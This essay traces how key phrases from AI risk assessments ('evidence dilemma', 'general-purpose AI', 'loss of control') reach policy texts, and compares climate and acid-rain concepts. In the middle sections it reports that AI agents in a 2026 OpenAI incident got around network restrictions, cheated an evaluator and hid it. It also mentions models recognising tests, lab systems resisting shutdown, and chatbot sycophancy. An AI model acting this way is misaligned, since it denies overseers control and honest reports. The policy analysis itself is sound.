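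Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Five of the 17, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. A general notice that several authors had unlisted affiliations was added in October 2024, but the article still did not specify which ones. The lack of disclosure was a real failing in an article that advised governments on regulating the industry.

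The two groups are closer on substance than this suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, which leaves plenty of room for less committal measures. Casper and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the milestones Bommasani's group set for researchers and policymakers, such as a taxonomy of risks, which they consider too vague for anyone to know when they have been met. The AI Risk Repository had arguably provided the taxonomy already. If a government makes action depend on such a vague milestone, opponents can always claim that it hasn't been reached.

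Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani were in the writing group for both full editions of the Safety Report. They disagree about how much evidence governments should require, but each could accept a statement that mentions the drawbacks of both acting early and waiting. That may partly explain why the evidence dilemma took this form.

### Policies that produce evidence

The two camps agree most readily on measures that would produce better evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They list 15 such goals and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more to meet them.

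*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), of which Bommasani was a lead writer, quotes the Safety Report's account of the dilemma and reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that carefully designed policy can speed up the scientific work that later policy will depend on. It also mentions indirect measures such as encouraging insurance, which could make companies bear more of the costs that their products impose on others. Insurance would probably also add to the evidence, since an insurer has to estimate a risk before setting a premium.

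Some measures of this kind cost governments very little. Outside researchers who test whether users can get around a model's safeguards usually break the developer's terms of service, and can lose their accounts or face legal action. In May 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour", a promise that companies would not punish research done in good faith. Governments could also require companies to report serious incidents, or to say how much time and access outside testers had before a release and whether they were free to publish bad results.

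In the model, all of these raise q, the chance that evidence arrives in time. Governments and companies have a good deal of influence over when evidence arrives, but in the dilemma it simply arrives in time or doesn't. Companies hold much of the relevant information, and q is low partly because the law lets them keep it to themselves.

More testing will not always solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Such a test could falsely reassure a government, which is worse than leaving it uncertain. This cannot happen in the model above, where evidence is assumed never to be wrong.

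Evidence is also useless if nobody acts on it. The model optimistically assumes that the government takes the measure as soon as the evidence arrives. Governments can make prompt action more likely by agreeing in advance what they will do if a test gives a certain result. An official who thinks AI will soon help novices make biological weapons and one who thinks it never will can still agree on what should happen if it does. Without such an agreement, governments can use further study to put off a decision.

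Framing the problem as an evidence dilemma favours one kind of remedy. If timely evidence is scarce, the obvious answer is to produce more of it through testing, disclosure, research and scientific assessments. Bengio and colleagues say they summarise what is known about AI risks in order to ease the dilemma. Scientists have an interest in recommending more research and assessments, but they are probably right that governments need them in this case.

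### How the phrase reached California

The most revealing use of the phrase outside the assessments is in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a hearing on 16 July. The committee has no formal connection with the Safety Report, so its use of the phrase is better evidence of the report's influence than use by the UN Panel or the California working group, which both share members with the report. The analysis cites the page of the 2025 edition where the dilemma appears, so the committee seems to have gone to the original, even though the working group had quoted the same passage a month earlier.

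The analysis quotes Bengio's description of the dilemma twice, each time including both the cost of acting early and the cost of waiting. But the way it introduces the quotation emphasises the cost of waiting. It first describes critics who think the evidence is too limited to justify regulation, then presents the quotation as a warning from the Safety Report in response. The half of the quotation about acting early supports the critics, but a legislator reading quickly could easily conclude that the Safety Report had rebutted them.

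The committee also applied the phrase to Governor Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, and wrote that he "emphasized the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma". Newsom doesn't use those words in the passage the committee quotes, and the 2025 edition came out four months after his veto. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected to a solution that lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The phrase summarizes his position well. It also made his veto a reason for the next bill, because a bill that produced evidence would answer his objection.

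SB 53 was easy to present this way. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable safeguards against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. SB 53, which later became law, mainly required them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This sequence fits the argument for evidence-producing policy well, but it doesn't show that the phrase caused the change. The bill's sponsors also needed something Newsom would sign, and they could have written much the same text without having heard of the evidence dilemma.

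### What the UN Panel left out

The UN Panel uses "evidence dilemma" in three places in its July 2026 report, and the meaning shifts between them. In the executive summary, the Panel says policymakers need evidence to make "informed" decisions, but by the time they have it, "it might be too late". It doesn't mention the risks of acting early. In its findings on governance, where it cites the 2026 Safety Report, the Panel says policymakers must either decide now "with insufficient scientific grounding" or wait until it may be too late. This version is closer to the original because it contains a choice, but it doesn't explain why poorly grounded decisions are bad.

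The remaining use comes at the end of a section about the difficulty of testing AI, where the Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". The section covers problems such as models that have memorised the answers to a test, and responses such as monitoring models after release. It doesn't discuss whether to act or wait, so "evidence dilemma" here means little more than a shortage of good measurements.

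The phrase changed further as the UN summarised the report for the public. A web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the dilemma an "evidence challenge", which is something to overcome rather than a choice between two risks. The United Nations' *AI explained*, which appeared on the website of the UN's India office in July 2026, restores the word "dilemma" but changes the risk of waiting from acting too late to prevent harm to relying on outdated evidence. It says that policymakers need reliable data before they introduce regulations, but that by then "the technology may already have moved on".

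| Text | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, January 2025, key findings | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Society may be unprepared, or unable to reduce the risk |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, April 2025 | Measures are more likely to be counterproductive | Not viable for severe harms |
| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, July 2025 | As in the 2025 Safety Report, which it quotes | As in the 2025 Safety Report, which it quotes |
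| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026, executive summary | Ineffective measures may become entrenched | Society may be vulnerable to serious harm |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026, opening of the risk management chapter | Not mentioned | Society may be vulnerable |
| United Nations report, July 2026, executive summary | Not mentioned | It may be too late to decide |
| United Nations report, July 2026, findings on governance | Decisions lack scientific grounding | It may be too late to intervene |
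| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, web page | Not mentioned | It may be too late to act on the evidence |
| United Nations explainer, July 2026 | Not mentioned | The technology may have moved on |

Bengio and colleagues left out the downside of acting early before the UN Panel did, in the opening of their chapter on risk management, although the section that follows mentions the downsides of both acting early and waiting. The shortened argument is close to Collingridge's, in which people know too little at first and can do too little later. But Collingridge also recommended reversible decisions, which limit the harm from early mistakes.

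Without that cost, the dilemma becomes an argument for acting now. If C is zero in the model, early action is better for every value of q below 1, however soon the evidence will come. The size of the measure also stops mattering. Suppose a total ban would prevent all of the harm but cost 200. The expected harm in the example above is only 100, so the ban would not be worth its cost even if timely evidence were impossible. Someone who knows only the cost of waiting can't see this, or why a less costly reporting rule might be better.

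The short version can also support the opposite conclusion. If policymakers need evidence before they can regulate, and the evidence always comes too late, a fatalist could conclude that regulation is pointless. The UN explainer is titled *Why the world needs to act now*, but its claim that governments need reliable data "before introducing regulations" is close to what advocates of waiting believe.

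In the Panel's defence, an executive summary has to be short, and the phrase "informed" decisions implies that uninformed ones are worse. The Panel also writes in the next sentence that existing governance instruments are fragmented and seldom measure whether they work, which suggests that acting without good evidence has already caused problems. A careful reader could connect these points, but the Panel could have made the connection explicit with one more clause, taken from the 2026 Safety Report, which it cites.

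The executive summary is also likely to reach more readers than the rest of the report. The Panel's website offers the summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. An official who reads neither language will find only the summary's version of the dilemma, which leaves out the downside of acting early.

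## How wording travels from a report to policy texts, and how to trace it

An assessment's wording changes in its executive summary. It also changes in the glossaries, press releases, news stories, advisers' memos and translations that officials may read, because the people who prepare them have to shorten or rephrase the original. Qualifications are the easiest thing to cut, because a sentence usually still makes sense without them.

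### Summaries and glossaries

The 2026 Safety Report defines general-purpose AI in three ways. In the note on scope, Bengio and colleagues describe it as able to perform a wide variety of tasks "across different contexts". The executive summary omits the phrase about contexts. The glossary omits both that phrase and the word "wide", but adds a contrast with AI specialised for one function or domain. A program that transcribes, translates and summarises phone calls might count as general-purpose AI under the glossary's definition, but probably not under the one in the note on scope.

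Glossary writers also shorten the definitions they quote. To warn readers that the EU uses "systemic risk" differently, the glossary quotes the AI Act but stops at "having a significant impact". This omits the Act's reference to the EU market and its condition that the risk can spread along the value chain. Anyone who copies the quotation into a briefing will pass on about half of the legal test as if it were the whole test.

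A shorter text can be more useful. The glossary's entry for "evidence dilemma" mentions both the risk of unnecessary regulation and the risk of serious harm, so it would serve an official better than the UN Panel's executive summary.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so any delegation can object to a missing qualification as well as to an unwelcome finding. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* found it unclear whether governments could filter the UN Panel's reports in a similar way. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September 2026 press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. That protects the text from political editing, but it leaves the Panel's own members to notice when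 a summary makes stronger claims than the chapters it summarizes.

### News stories

In its July executive summary, the United Nations report cites one study on the length of "certain software tasks" that leading AI systems can complete. If the trend continues, the Panel adds, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reprints a UN News story in which agents "will soon complete" such tasks, without the condition. In a news-agency story, Olivia Le Poidevin kept a hedge ("potentially") but changed the length of certain software tasks to AI's "task complexity". A task can be long without being complex, such as typing out a phone book.

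The trend has continued since July, so dropping the condition probably didn't mislead anyone about programming. But dropping "software" could mislead a ministry planning for nursing or construction, which the figure doesn't cover.

Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, made a bolder change. The Panel had written that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. Rudaw reported that there is no scientific guarantee that AI "will remain under human control", which is a much stronger claim, because an agent can violate an instruction and still be under human control. The Panel also says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, so the reporter may have merged two sentences. Rudaw also reported that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, but left out the Panel's detail that this happened in laboratory settings.

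*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* shows how quickly a word can change its meaning. It is the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the subject of the September press release. The brief describes AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity between May and July 2026. It reports that the agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

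The press release concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The headline of Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) applies the verb to the safeguards themselves. The UN News version, which Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reprints, makes the claim about "current firewalls". A model of safeguarding is a general approach, while a firewall is a particular product that blocks unwanted network connections. An official who reads only the UN News version might reasonably think the problem is one of network security.

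Xinhua follows the press release almost word for word, but its editors left out the two sentences that showed how far the warning went: the definition of loss of control and the statement that the brief "does not predict severe loss of control".

Journalists also tend to omit the rule that these bodies make no recommendations. According to the Panel's web page, the brief reviews approaches from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options, "rather than issuing recommendations", but UN News reported in its headline that the Panel was calling for stronger safeguards. The press release had encouraged this reading by quoting Panel member Qinghua Lu as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards". Lu may give advice that the Panel as a body may not, but few readers of a news story will notice the difference.

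Global Issues copied UN News, which worked from both the press release and the brief, so someone who cites Global Issues on the brief is three versions away from the brief itself.

Advisers also pass wording on. In May 2025, four months after the first full Safety Report, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative commented on the UN Panel's draft mandate. Its paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed a working group to produce an agreed definition of risk, covering malicious use, loss of control and malfunction. These are the Safety Report's terms, but the paper lists loss of control alongside malfunction instead of under it and doesn't mention systemic risks.

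### The definition of an AI system

The definition of an "AI system" is easier to trace than most wording because four dated texts share parts of it. The OECD wrote one version in 2019 and revised it in 2023, the EU used much of the revision in the AI Act, and the UN Panel wrote its own in July 2026. Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, compares the four in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026).

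| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | UN Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| Autonomy | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying levels | Systems "vary" in it | "Designed to operate" with varying levels | "Varying degrees" |
| Inference | Not mentioned | The system infers from its input how to generate outputs | As in OECD, 2023 | As in OECD, 2023, in fewer words |
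| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content | As in OECD, 2023 | Adds actions |
| Effect on surroundings | Influences "real or virtual environments" | Can influence "physical or virtual environments" | As in OECD, 2023 | Not mentioned |
| Learning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems "perceive, learn and act" |

According to *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, a repost of a press report, EU negotiators paused their work on defining AI until the OECD had finished revising its own definition. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from a German law journal, printed the text the OECD adopted on 8 November 2023 and expected the EU to incorporate it.

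The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system shares 30 consecutive words with the OECD's 2023 definition, from "that, for explicit or implicit objectives" to "virtual environments". An overlap this long is unusually clear evidence of copying.

The Act also contains eight consecutive words from the OECD's 2019 version, "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just removed. The EU probably never dropped the idea of design, although Salvaggio describes the EU as restoring it. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 already had those eight words, as well as "explicit or implicit objectives", a phrase the OECD formally adopted five months later. The two institutions had probably been reading each other's drafts, so influence ran in both directions even in this well-documented case.

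The UN Panel's definition shares only nine consecutive words with the OECD's, and the Panel names no source for it. The Panel pairs "autonomy and adaptiveness", as the OECD does, while the Act separates the two. This weakly suggests that the Panel's members worked from the OECD text rather than the Act.

### Where the designers went

Salvaggio objects that people gradually disappear from these definitions. In 2019, the wording indicated that humans defined the objectives and that somebody designed the system. By 2026, both references were gone. He calls the result "the system from nowhere", a product that seems to have no makers.

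He finds the same habit in the rest of the Panel's report. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy". Salvaggio answers that companies strengthened the tendency by training models on people's ratings of their answers, and that executives then released the models. Better research on chatbots is the remedy if the chatbot developed the fault, but if a company trained it in and sold it, the remedy may be a rule about what companies can reward in training. He approves of one sentence in the report, which names "design and deployment decisions" as the main drivers of harm, but he thinks the definition undermines it.

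He expects the wording to spread, especially to countries with no AI researchers of their own. The UN hopes for something similar. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, praised the report in the UN's July 2026 press release for putting AI's unequal benefits "into a shared scientific language for the first time".

The OECD's blog post *What is AI?* explains that the OECD removed "human-defined" because a developer may not know what objectives a model has picked up from its training data, as with a language model trained to predict the next word. Under the 2019 wording, a company might have escaped responsibility for such a model by arguing that nobody had defined its objectives, so the model wasn't an AI system.

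The post also argues for a definition that is neutral between techniques. There is no sharp line between AI and other software, and what the public considers AI keeps changing. Software that reads printed text once counted as AI and mostly no longer does, although it uses textbook AI methods. The OECD therefore preferred a broad definition, which each government can narrow for a particular purpose.

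A definition can mention people and still be neutral about techniques. Adding "that people build and deploy", for example, would cover every method anyone has thought of. The UN Panel's definition is also less neutral than the OECD's. The Panel writes that current AI is unified by learning from "experience represented by data". A program that reasons about a factory using facts and rules that engineers typed in counts as an AI system under the OECD's definition, but it has learned nothing from experience.

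Officials copied the OECD's definition without its commentary, as they usually do, and so left out what the OECD said about people. According to the blog post, an AI system's objectives can always be traced back to a human, and responsibility for harm "ultimately rests with humans". The omission did little damage in the AI Act, because its other articles put duties on the companies that provide and use AI. The UN Panel cannot impose duties, so its readers depend more on how it describes things.

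Salvaggio overstates his case when he writes that the responsible people are effectively absent from the Panel's report. The Panel discusses at length how few companies and countries control AI. It tends to name companies when describing who has power, but not when describing what goes wrong. He also cites no policy text that has copied the definition, which was two weeks old when he wrote.

The September brief comes closer to what he wanted. It includes a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand, and that the behaviour they describe follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, quote the note and object that the Panel then forgets it. Elsewhere, the brief says that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit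 the group. Tucker and colleagues would rather treat the incident as a failure of corporate oversight, with liability as the remedy. The brief discusses liability but also lists difficulties with it, such as proving causation.

The press release leaves out the note and warns of agents that "adopt goals of their own", a phrase Xinhua copied. If the Panel wants readers to connect an agent's behaviour with a company's decisions, it will have to make that connection in the sentences that people copy.

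### Two definitions of loss of control

In the 2026 Safety Report, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The glossary instead uses "no clear path to regaining control". If people could stop a system only by switching off every large data centre in a country, the first wording would apply but the second arguably would not, because there would be a clear, though ruinous, path to regaining control.

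According to the UN Panel's September brief, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. This definition depends on whether people can count on having control, whereas the Safety Report's depends on whether they could get it back.

The OpenAI incident falls between the two. People stopped the agents, so it was not a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense. Bengio and colleagues explicitly set aside present cases of unwanted behaviour, and wrote in February that current systems pose no immediate risk of this kind. Under the Panel's wording, one could argue that control had already failed, since the agents repeatedly got around the limits OpenAI had set. The Panel itself claims only that the risk factors came together, and it treats "severe" loss of control, which is closer to the Safety Report's meaning, as a separate question.

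An official who compares the two documents could easily conclude that loss of control went from a hypothesis to a near miss in seven months. Part of that change is real, because a serious incident had happened outside the laboratory, but the rest comes from the later document's lower threshold for what counts as loss of control. UN News then raised the threshold again, probably by accident, when it left out "reliably" and wrote of fears that humans will one day be unable to "steer, constrain or stop AI". Without that word, the definition describes something close to the Safety Report's scenario.

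The three risk factors seem to have come from the Safety Report, which lists sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. In the September press release, Bengio names a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and "an environment that allows it". Because he leads both bodies, the match is weak evidence of influence on outsiders. The press release wording is also narrower. "A misaligned goal" suggests only an unintended propensity, whereas in the Safety Report a harmful propensity can also arise because a person designs or instructs an AI system to undermine control.

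Neither body's main definition covers what the Safety Report calls *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control themselves. For example, a welfare ministry has lost control in the everyday sense if software decides its cases and staff approve each one unread. The report mentions passive loss of control in a footnote and discusses similar problems under human autonomy.

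### Translation

heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* shows what can happen to "general-purpose AI" between languages. The German technology site published the article in German, then translated it into English with what it calls technical assistance and an editor's review. The English version explains general-purpose AI as "models and systems of general artificial intelligence" and later uses "general artificial intelligence" alone. Most English readers will take that to mean artificial general intelligence, from which the 2025 edition had carefully distinguished its subject. The article also names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so an attentive reader can work out what it is about. The error could have come in on the way into German or on the way back.

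In the same article, "malicious use" becomes "misuse", which can include carelessness. This change may not come from translation, since the Safety Report's executive summary also uses "misuse". The article ends by saying that the Safety Report "calls for" protecting critical infrastructure and building tools to detect AI-generated content. The Safety Report discusses such measures but makes no specific policy recommendations.

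Translators into European languages can get some help from EU law. The AI Act exists in every official EU language, so German has a fixed term that means roughly "AI model with a general purpose of use", and French has *à usage général*, "for general use". The French phrase is easily distinguished from *intelligence artificielle générale*, the term for artificial general intelligence.

The terms "general-purpose AI" and "artificial general intelligence" are harder to keep apart in Chinese. The usual name for artificial general intelligence, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also a literal translation of "general-purpose AI", so a translator has to add something to distinguish them.

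The executive summary of the report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term "general-purpose models" without defining it. The definition is only in the full report, which the Panel has not published in Chinese, Arabic, Russian or Spanish, so translators into those languages have no official wording to follow.

### What a matching phrase can prove

A phrase is weaker evidence of influence if the drafters were likely to use it anyway. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a national strategy's drafters relied on the Safety Report. Drafters who relied on it would use "general-purpose AI" 90% of the time, and others 60% of the time, because the term is also in EU law. Finding the term in the strategy multiplies the odds that its drafters relied on the report by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 20% to about 27%.

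Now suppose that drafters who relied on the report would use "evidence dilemma" 20% of the time, and others 0.2% of the time. Finding the phrase multiplies the odds that the drafters relied on the report by 100, raising the probability to about 96%. Not finding it hardly changes the probability, which falls to about 17%. A search for distinctive wording can therefore provide strong evidence of influence, but it will miss most cases.

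The wording of a definition can reveal more about its source than the term it defines. "A wide variety of tasks" points to the Safety Report or the Bletchley Declaration, and "a wide range of distinct tasks" points to the AI Act. A long run of shared words also helps, such as the 30 in the Act's definition of an AI system. Somebody still has to read the documents to catch paraphrases like the Australian government's.

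Copied mistakes are especially useful for tracing wording to its source. Scholars use shared errors to work out which medieval manuscript a scribe copied from, because two scribes rarely make the same odd mistake independently. The Safety Report's glossary quotes the AI Act's definition of systemic risk but stops at "having a significant impact". If a ministry's quotation stopped at the same point, that would suggest its staff had copied it from the glossary rather than from the Act.

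A citation does not prove that a text took its wording from the source it cites. The UN's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* warns of "loss of control" and lists the 2025 Safety Report among its further resources. The Board evidently knew the report, but it could have taken the phrase from elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues themselves trace the underlying worry back to Alan Turing.

Another method is to count how often a term appears before and after an assessment comes out, but other events in the same period can also affect the count. The first full Safety Report appeared in January 2025, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began that August, so either could explain a rise in the use of "general-purpose AI" that year. A researcher could also count a phrase that belongs to the Act alone, such as "high-impact capabilities". If both phrases became more common together,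 the Act would be the likelier cause. Looking separately at countries that do little business with the EU would also help.

The texts being compared can also change. The Panel published its September brief as an advance unedited version and promised updates, and its web page already gives the brief two slightly different titles. Anyone tracing the wording needs to record which version they used.

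No published study seems to isolate the effect of the Safety Report or the UN Panel on the language of AI policy, though researchers have measured that language for other purposes. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found that 73 mentioned transparency and 68 mentioned justice or fairness. Stanford's AI Index counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 the year before. Sun and colleagues collected definitions of AI models and systems in a review of official and technical documents.

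For now, the evidence consists of individual cases, and its strength differs among the three main concepts. "Evidence dilemma" is the strongest evidence of influence, because the phrase seems to have started with the Safety Report. The three-way sorting of risks is the next strongest. "Malicious use" or "systemic risk" alone could have come from many places, but all three headings together, covering the same risks, are hard to explain without the report. "General-purpose AI" is the weakest, because a drafter could have taken it from the AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration or a colleague. It is also by far the most widely used of the three, so most of any influence the assessments have had on everyday policy language may have come through this term, where it is hardest to detect.

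## How long concepts from climate and biodiversity assessments have lasted

Environmental assessments go back decades, so governments have had time to adopt their concepts, act on them and change their minds. If concepts outlast decisions, a concept should stay in use after governments drop the measures they based on it.

### Why ideas might last

The case for expecting this comes mostly from Carol Weiss. Her *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) reports on interviews with 155 senior officials in American federal, state and local mental health agencies. While 11% said they never consciously used social science research in reaching decisions, only 7% could describe a specific use. Half described general uses, such as keeping up with their field. Another 10% said they used research but couldn't say how, and 22% said it affected their work without their being aware of it.

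Weiss concluded that officials mix research with what they learn from newspapers, conversations and their own experience, and then forget where each idea came from. "It is very difficult for me to sort out where I got this information," one of them told her. She called this gradual absorption "knowledge creep".

Decisions were almost as hard to identify. In trial interviews, a question about the decisions people made caused them so much discomfort that the researchers asked about their main functions instead. Federal officials said Congress made the real decisions, state officials said they mostly passed on money with conditions attached, and people at local clinics felt bound by everyone else's rules. Weiss argued that policy often "accretes" from small steps. For example, a local programme might ask a federal agency what to do when it has more applicants than places, and a staff member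 improvises an answer. When three more cities ask, the staff repeat the advice, and it soon becomes policy without anyone having adopted it.

Ideas absorbed like this should be hard to remove, because an assumption that thousands of officials share and none remembers learning is much harder to attack than a report. Research can spread this way even when its goals differ from those of the people in charge, according to AcaWiki's summary of Weiss's 1979 article.

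For the same reasons, it is hard to credit anyone with the idea. Officials who have forgotten where an assumption came from can't tell an interviewer. In 1993 Weiss suggested that decision-makers might take five or ten years, or longer, to respond to consistent evidence, and other events can influence them in that time. She also interviewed each official only once, so she could see that they had absorbed research but not how long they retained it.

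### What surveys of officials measured

In the best-known early survey, published in 1975, Nathan Caplan and two colleagues at the University of Michigan interviewed 204 senior officials in the US executive branch. They collected 575 examples of social science in use, nearly three per person. Even so, they thought asking for examples was artificial. In a passage that Weiss quotes, they wrote that it required an official "to atomize his conception of social reality".

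In 2004, Nabil Amara, Mathieu Ouimet and Réjean Landry published a larger survey, of 833 officials in Canadian government agencies. They asked separately about instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use of university research. All three were common, and conceptual use was more frequent than instrumental.

The results of such surveys are hard to compare because many researchers think different purposes need different definitions of "use", according to the National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012).

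A more basic difficulty is that these surveys measured how common each kind of use was, not how long it lasted. An agency that took up ten new concepts a year and dropped each one after a year would have ten in use at any time. An agency that took up one a year and kept each for ten years would also have ten in use, and a survey taken on a single day couldn't tell the two apart. Measuring durability requires following concepts over time.

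The Global Environmental Assessment project, based at Harvard, came closer to this by following assessments through case studies. Its researchers first looked for policies that governments would not have adopted without an assessment. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) explain in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* that this would have missed much of what was happening, so the researchers also looked for changes in beliefs, institutions and ways of framing an issue. In Maine and Hawai'i, for example, projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy but contributed to longer-term changes in how both states dealt with the issue. This fits Weiss's account, although a project that defines influence more broadly will find more of it.

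### Critical loads

A critical load is the amount of a pollutant that an ecosystem can receive without significant harm, according to current knowledge. Thin soils on granite, common in Scandinavia, neutralise little acid, so they have low critical loads, while chalky soils can take much more. Scientists working with the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, a treaty among European and North American countries, agreed on this definition at a workshop in Sweden in 1988.

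A 1985 protocol set the same target for every participating country: to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. A second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, instead based its targets on the gap between the sulphur that fell on each area and that area's critical load. Negotiators aimed to close about 60% of the gap.

Closing the same percentage of each area's gap between the sulphur it receives and its critical load can give very different results from cutting sulphur by the same percentage everywhere. If one area receives 30 units and has a critical load of 10, closing 60% of the gap brings it down to 18, a cut of 40%. If another area has the same critical load but receives only 12 units, closing 60% of its gap requires a cut of just 10%. Cutting both by 30% would leave the first area at 21, still more than twice its critical load, and bring the second down to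 8.4, lower than necessary. Because sulphur crosses borders, negotiators used a computer model to find the cheapest combination of national cuts that would achieve the desired result. Some governments then promised smaller cuts than the model had calculated.

The sulphur targets of 1985 and 1994 have long expired. Governments agreed on new ones in the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which also covers nitrogen and ozone pollution, and amended them in 2012. Although the targets have changed repeatedly, scientists have kept much the same definition of a critical load and still map where pollution exceeds it.

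The concept spread partly for political reasons. Acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe over time. Clark and colleagues, summarising a study by Stacy VanDeveer, attribute this largely to political change rather than to better assessments. After 1989, many governments in the region wanted to join the European Union, which gave them a new reason to care about western environmental standards.

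The Netherlands offers a clearer test, because its highest administrative court struck down a major nitrogen policy in May 2019. Under that policy, the government had issued permits to farms and building projects since 2015 on the expectation that nitrogen pollution would fall later. The critical load remained in use after the ruling and became more important. A law that took effect in 2021 required the government to bring 74% of nitrogen-sensitive protected land below its critical load by 2035, with an interim goal of 50% by 2030. In January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered the state to meet the 2030 goal.

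By then, critical loads faced political opposition. The coalition that took office in July 2024 promised to replace them in the law with a different standard, but it collapsed in June 2025 before doing so. Few voters had any reason to object to critical loads when only modellers and diplomats dealt with them, but they became as exposed to politics as any other rule once they were used to decide which farms could expand.

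### Carbon budgets and net zero

The carbon budget rests on a finding that several research groups published in 2009: the warming caused by carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. For any limit on warming, there is therefore a fixed amount left to emit:

remaining budget ≈ (warming limit − warming so far − further warming from other causes) ÷ warming per tonne of carbon dioxide

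In its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated that the world had warmed by about 1.07°C, and that each further 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would add about 0.45°C. A 1.5°C limit therefore leaves 0.43°C of further warming. If other gases and changes in air pollution add roughly 0.2°C, the remaining 0.23°C allows about 510 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's central figure, after smaller corrections, was 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, or about twelve years of emissions at the then-current rate.

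Net zero follows from the same arithmetic. If warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted, it stops only when people emit no more than they remove.

The IPCC first put a global carbon budget in a summary for policymakers in 2013. The Paris Agreement, adopted two years later, used neither "carbon budget" nor "net zero". In Article 4, governments agreed to aim for a "balance" between emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of the century, which is close to net zero but also covers gases other than carbon dioxide. The phrase "net zero" became common after the IPCC reported in October 2018 that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean reaching net zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050. In June 2019 Britain raised its legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut in greenhouse gases to 100%. New Zealand passed a net-zero law that November, and the EU did so in 2021.

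Britain has used "carbon budget" in law since 2008, five years before that IPCC summary, for the five-year caps that Parliament sets on national emissions. A government can change the law to loosen these caps, but not the global budget. The concept has lasted internationally even though governments have never agreed on how to divide the global budget between countries, which is the decision it most obviously calls for.

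The carbon budget affected a court decision in Germany. An official advisory council had used IPCC figures to estimate Germany's share at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. In 2021 the Constitutional Court noted that emissions allowed under the existing climate law would use up nearly all of this by 2030, leaving later generations to make drastic cuts. It ordered parliament to set out how emissions would be cut after 2030, and parliament also moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

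Several governments have since weakened climate measures while keeping net zero as a goal. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, delayed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, but said he still supported net zero by 2050. His successors restored the 2030 date. In October 2025 New Zealand announced that it would lower its 2050 target for cutting methane from 24–47% to 14–24%, but kept its net zero target for carbon dioxide. President Trump went further in January 2025, revoking President Biden's order that committed the federal government's own operations to net zero by 2050. Net zero remained in state law, including a 2022 California act with a 2045 target.

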